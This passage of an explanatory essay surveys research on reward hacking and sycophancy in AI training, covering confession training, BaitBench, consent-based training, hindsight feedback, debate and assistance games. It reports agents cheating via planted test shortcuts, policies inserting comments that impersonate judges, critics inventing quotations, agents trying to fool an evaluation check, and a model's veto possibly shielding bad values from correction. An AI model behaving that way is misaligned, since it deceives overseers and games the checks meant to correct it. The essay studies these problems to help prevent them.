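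The early evidence is encouraging but limited. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method had a low rate of missed misbehaviour. A small reproduction on the personal site abhishuoza used a model with about 8 billion parameters that persistently hacked its task. The model's confessions became more honest with training, even under instructions that pressed it to be dishonest. They did not become more honest under an explicit jailbreak, a prompt meant to override the model's training. Honesty also depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work, because a model can't confess a failure it hasn't detected, such as a flight booking that didn't go through.

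Confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answers, so it could affect how well the model does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is switched off while the main model answers, so training it cannot change the main model's behaviour.

Simply asking an agent to reflect appears to achieve much less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised a public test score but did not work on hidden data. In one task, the same data sources, such as individual users or devices, appeared in both the training set and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's past results instead of learning to predict new ones. Judges classified 57.1% of all runs as cheating.

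A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. The researchers then asked agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid and give a short reason before submitting their work. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents cheated in 55.6% (35 of 63) without this reflection and 56.3% (40 of 71) with it. Because the samples are small, the true effect could be as large as about 17 points in either direction, so a modest improvement is still possible but a dramatic one is ruled out.

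In runs that both judges classified as cheating, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. Reflection added little that they did not already know, and the score still rewarded the shortcut. This gives some reason for optimism about confessions, because an agent that has noticed its own cheating can report it. BaitBench tested whether reflection changes what agents do, not whether a separate reward would make them report it honestly.

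### Letting a model refuse its own training updates

A more speculative proposal, consent-based training, would let a model decide which of its experiences should change it. Developers would save a copy of the model before reinforcement learning begins, and that copy would approve or reject each attempt before the learning algorithm could reinforce it. If a delivery robot saved time by driving over a pavement and hitting pedestrians, the copy would reject the attempt, however high its score. Developers could also consult copies from later stages of training and investigate when they disagreed.

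The saved copy is another model judge, and its veto is equivalent to adding an extremely large penalty to the reward, so training would favour attempts that look acceptable to the copy. Freezing the copy would not solve this, since policies have learned to exploit frozen judges too. Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations before training, which worked much like a veto, but their policies still learned to manipulate simulated users.

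The proposal also assumes that the model already has good values and understands enough to apply them. If its values are poor, a right to refuse could protect them from correction, much as the agent in the grid world avoids the user who would fix its settings. Developers could keep the power to overrule a refusal, but they would then need their own way to tell a principled refusal from a self-serving one.

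### Scores that matter even when they are not rewards

Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its self-grades even when they aren't used as a reward. It might do so to win people's trust, get itself deployed or influence which data a company selects for future training. Their experiment with small models wasn't designed to detect this.

*MONA* acknowledges that a model might pursue multi-step hacks for reasons it acquired elsewhere, even though the method removes the reward for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to fool a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up, which shows that even a false belief about evaluation can change behaviour. Those agents seem to have wanted to pass their tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence that models will inflate their evaluations to influence deployment. Africa and Ting argue that, to guard against such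 inflation, developers will probably have to verify that a model cannot influence any channel they use to evaluate it, including channels that do not affect its reward.

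## Safeguards that change what is asked, when and of whom

Preventing an agent from interfering with its scoring does not help when the judge is honestly mistaken. Other safeguards are meant to get a better judgement from the same people, or to make better use of a poor one.

### Rating after the consequences

The value of advice depends on what happens when people act on it, but someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has not yet used the television they chose. Their rating is partly a forecast, based mostly on information from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

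They compare two estimates of how well things will go for the user:

- The foresight value is the expected benefit given what the user now believes about the world.
- The hindsight value is the expected benefit given the outcomes that really occur, or that a simulator produces.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by falsely claiming that a television has a feature, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a choice that turns out better.

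Raters can't wait for every consequence. If they see *N* steps of what follows, and γ is the discount factor, whatever happens later can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

Waiting is slow, and letting people act on bad advice just to collect their ratings would be hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. Their assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, had to ask about the features. Each customer insisted on one feature, such as 8K resolution. The customer talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop that had served it better. In the hindsight version, before choosing between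 the shops, the customer learned whether its purchases had the required feature.

The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons and measured true utility separately. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scored 0.77. For one of the models, the results on a scale from −1 to 1 were:

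| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After seeing outcomes simulated by the assistant's own, much smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to play the customer, half with each kind of assistant. After rating the assistant, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the assistant again and could return the product.

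| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing these assistants by their end-of-chat ratings would have seen almost no difference. This is strong evidence for asking for feedback later in cases where a customer has a definite requirement and can soon find out whether the product meets it, but few questions about careers or relationships are like that.

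Hindsight also shows users what happened but little about the alternatives. In one case, an assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and never mentioned a $770 one that also had them. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable, but not that they had paid $180 more than they needed to. Real users usually can't see every option, as raters in a simulation can.

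Two problems from earlier remain. Bob would still approve of his conversion in hindsight, and rating outcomes restores the credit that MONA removes for multi-step strategies.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator matter less than errors in the user's beliefs. The simulator can predict outcomes without using the conversation, so the assistant's claims cannot inflate the predicted outcome. With the smaller simulator, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports their argument.

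The argument has a gap, however, because the simulator needs accurate information about what the user chose, and the assistant influences that choice. Suppose a simulator wrongly records every television labelled "8K-ready" as having an 8K screen. An assistant that steers customers towards those televisions earns full reward, even though the customers get the wrong product.

Evidence from a related setting shows that training can lead an agent to such errors. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a shopping agent inside a language model that simulated an online shop and predicted whether each purchase met the request. They then replayed the agent's actions in the shop's actual software. The simulator had wrongly counted 37 of 1,024 attempts as successes after 30 updates, and 131 on the same tasks after 75 updates, while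 the number wrongly counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12.

This agent bought things itself. An adviser would have to exploit the simulator through its customers' choices, which is probably harder, but a similar remedy may work for both. After 150 updates, the agent trained only in the simulator succeeded on 56.5% of 200 real test tasks, compared with 63.5% for one trained only in the real shop. An agent that started in the real shop and then used it for a random half of the tasks reached 68.5%. Its lead over the agent trained only in the real shop could be chance with so few test tasks, but the result suggests that developers don't need to follow up every outcome.

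Choosing the follow-ups well also helps. In a separate comparison, Mao and colleagues could check only a quarter of the groups of attempts used in each update. The success rate was 61.0% when they chose the groups where a check would probably change the update most, compared with 53.5% when they chose at random.

### Helping the rater find flaws

A rater who can't wait for the consequences may still judge better with help, such as a critique written by another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but also that critics sometimes invent problems. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people working with a critic model called CriticGPT did better than people alone, but no better than the AI by itself.

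How raters receive this help affects how much they rely on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a finding that people avoid over-relying on a model when they see its evidence but not its answer. When they do see the answer, they rely on it most where the model's confidence is low, which is where their own judgement is most needed.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them, so the judge hears each answer criticised by a model that is trying to win. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known developments in science and technology. People gave an answer, saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

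In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be wrong, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This resembles ordinary RLHF, in which the rater hears only the assistant's side. Debate was clearly more useful, though more than 40% of final judgements were still wrong.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

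For training, the more important question is whether a critic keeps a judge reliable while the policy learns to fool it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems:

1. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, writes a short critique of it.
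3. A weaker, frozen model reads both and gives eight verdicts.
4. If a share *r* of the verdicts accept the solution, its writer earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. With a critic, solutions late in training did not contain them, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two-point gain from the critic, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

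The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and late in training they rarely conceded. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the writer a chance to reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

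Debate can therefore reduce misleading answers, at least in mathematics, if designers also restrain the critic. Whether it works for everyday help depends on what the critic can see. Earlier studies found that debate works best when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a booking system's log. Debate is harder to apply to advice. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may struggle to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when a question has no objective answer. A critic rewarded for every rejection would also find fault with good advice.

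### Treating a rating as evidence

Better ratings are still something for an agent to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different objective. In their model, which researchers now often call an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's true reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ),

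where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does. A thumbs-up earns the robot nothing by itself and matters only as a clue to θ.

Suppose an assistant is reviewing a user's business plan and thinks the user is equally likely to want encouragement or criticism. It can write a plain, encouraging reply or a flattering one:

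| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up from a user who wants encouragement | Chance from a user who wants criticism | Probability of "wants encouragement" after a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Flattering | 95% | 90% | 51% |

By Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that the user wants encouragement by the chance of a thumbs-up from a user who does, divided by the chance from a user who doesn't. This ratio is 3 for the plain reply and about 1.06 for the flattering one. Almost everyone gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, so that rating is almost no evidence of what the user wants.

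The assistant also has a reason to avoid flattery. If it uses the rating to choose the more likely approach for the next review, it will choose correctly 80% of the time after a plain reply but only 52.5% after a flattering one. An assistant trained to maximise thumbs-ups would flatter, since that raises the approval rate from 60% to 92.5%.

All of this depends on the assistant knowing how flattery affects people's ratings. Suppose it wrongly believes that flattery makes no difference and uses the percentages for the plain reply. After three flattering replies and three thumbs-ups, it multiplies the odds by 3 each time and becomes 96% sure that the user wants encouragement, when the correct percentages would make it only 54% sure. If the ratings are independent, a user who wants criticism will give three thumbs-ups 73% of the time, so the assistant will often be confidently wrong, and collecting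 more ratings would only strengthen its mistake.

The same error lets the assistant influence what it learns. A single flattering reply raises the probability it assigns to "wants encouragement" from 50% to 70%, averaged over both kinds of user and both possible ratings. With a correct model of the user, the average would stay at 50%. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if an agent can push it in a chosen direction, and warns that an agent may sacrifice reward to do so. It adds that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for any assistant that learns from its users' corrections.

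An assistant can misread people even without any flattery. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, so working alone they would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of their preferences, and that expects people to act as if alone, would conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does best by choosing an action that teaches the robot, and a robot that takes it for an ordinary choice may draw the wrong conclusion. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should infer from one action depends on the person's whole policy.

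For years, researchers could solve these games only in very small worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. With a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 70.8% to 79.8%. Real players also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and a player removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

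Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's real goal instead of their feedback. In Minecraft, the finished house was specified during training, so a program could score every block. Most requests for help have no such specification. The researchers hope to extend the method to language models, but developers would probably have to train them with simulated users whose wishes are known. The results would then depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones, including how they respond to flattery. The original game also assumes that θ never changes, so it can't be used to decide whether an assistant should nudge Diana to exercise.

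### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues would train their opt-in wellbeing mode on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks them through with the user, and a coach challenges the user. A student with an essay due tomorrow could get a finished essay from the concierge or questions about her draft from the coach.

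The proposed training signals take widely different amounts of effort to produce. Those that take the least score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or offering comfort without endorsing the user's version of events. Those that take the most compare whole conversations by their results, ranking one that left the user with greater clarity above one that the user later regretted. Developers would also set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

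The signals that are easy to collect have the same weakness as any judge that reads only text. Regret is closer to what matters, but people can regret only what they find out about. The customer who bought the $950 dishwasher has no reason to regret it until they learn about the $770 one.

Under the proposal, the assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. This might catch harm that no single reply causes, though it requires the assistant to monitor people when they are most vulnerable.

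Some people think product design could achieve this without changing training, for instance by adding a menu of roles to an ordinary model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such features, but they report no experiment comparing the two approaches. OpenAI's training for beneficial traits improved results on tests of sycophancy, which gives their reply some support.

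They also want companies to disclose whether each mode is optimised for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to repeat wellbeing tests after every major update. Companies have already published some relevant measurements, including those from trials by OpenAI and MIT and by Google DeepMind, but each came from a single study of particular models.

After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised sycophancy tests, which measure how a model behaves. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-ups that would measure what happens to its users. Denton and colleagues at Google write that evidence about long-term effects generally becomes available after a model is developed and rarely influences its training objectives, data or evaluations.
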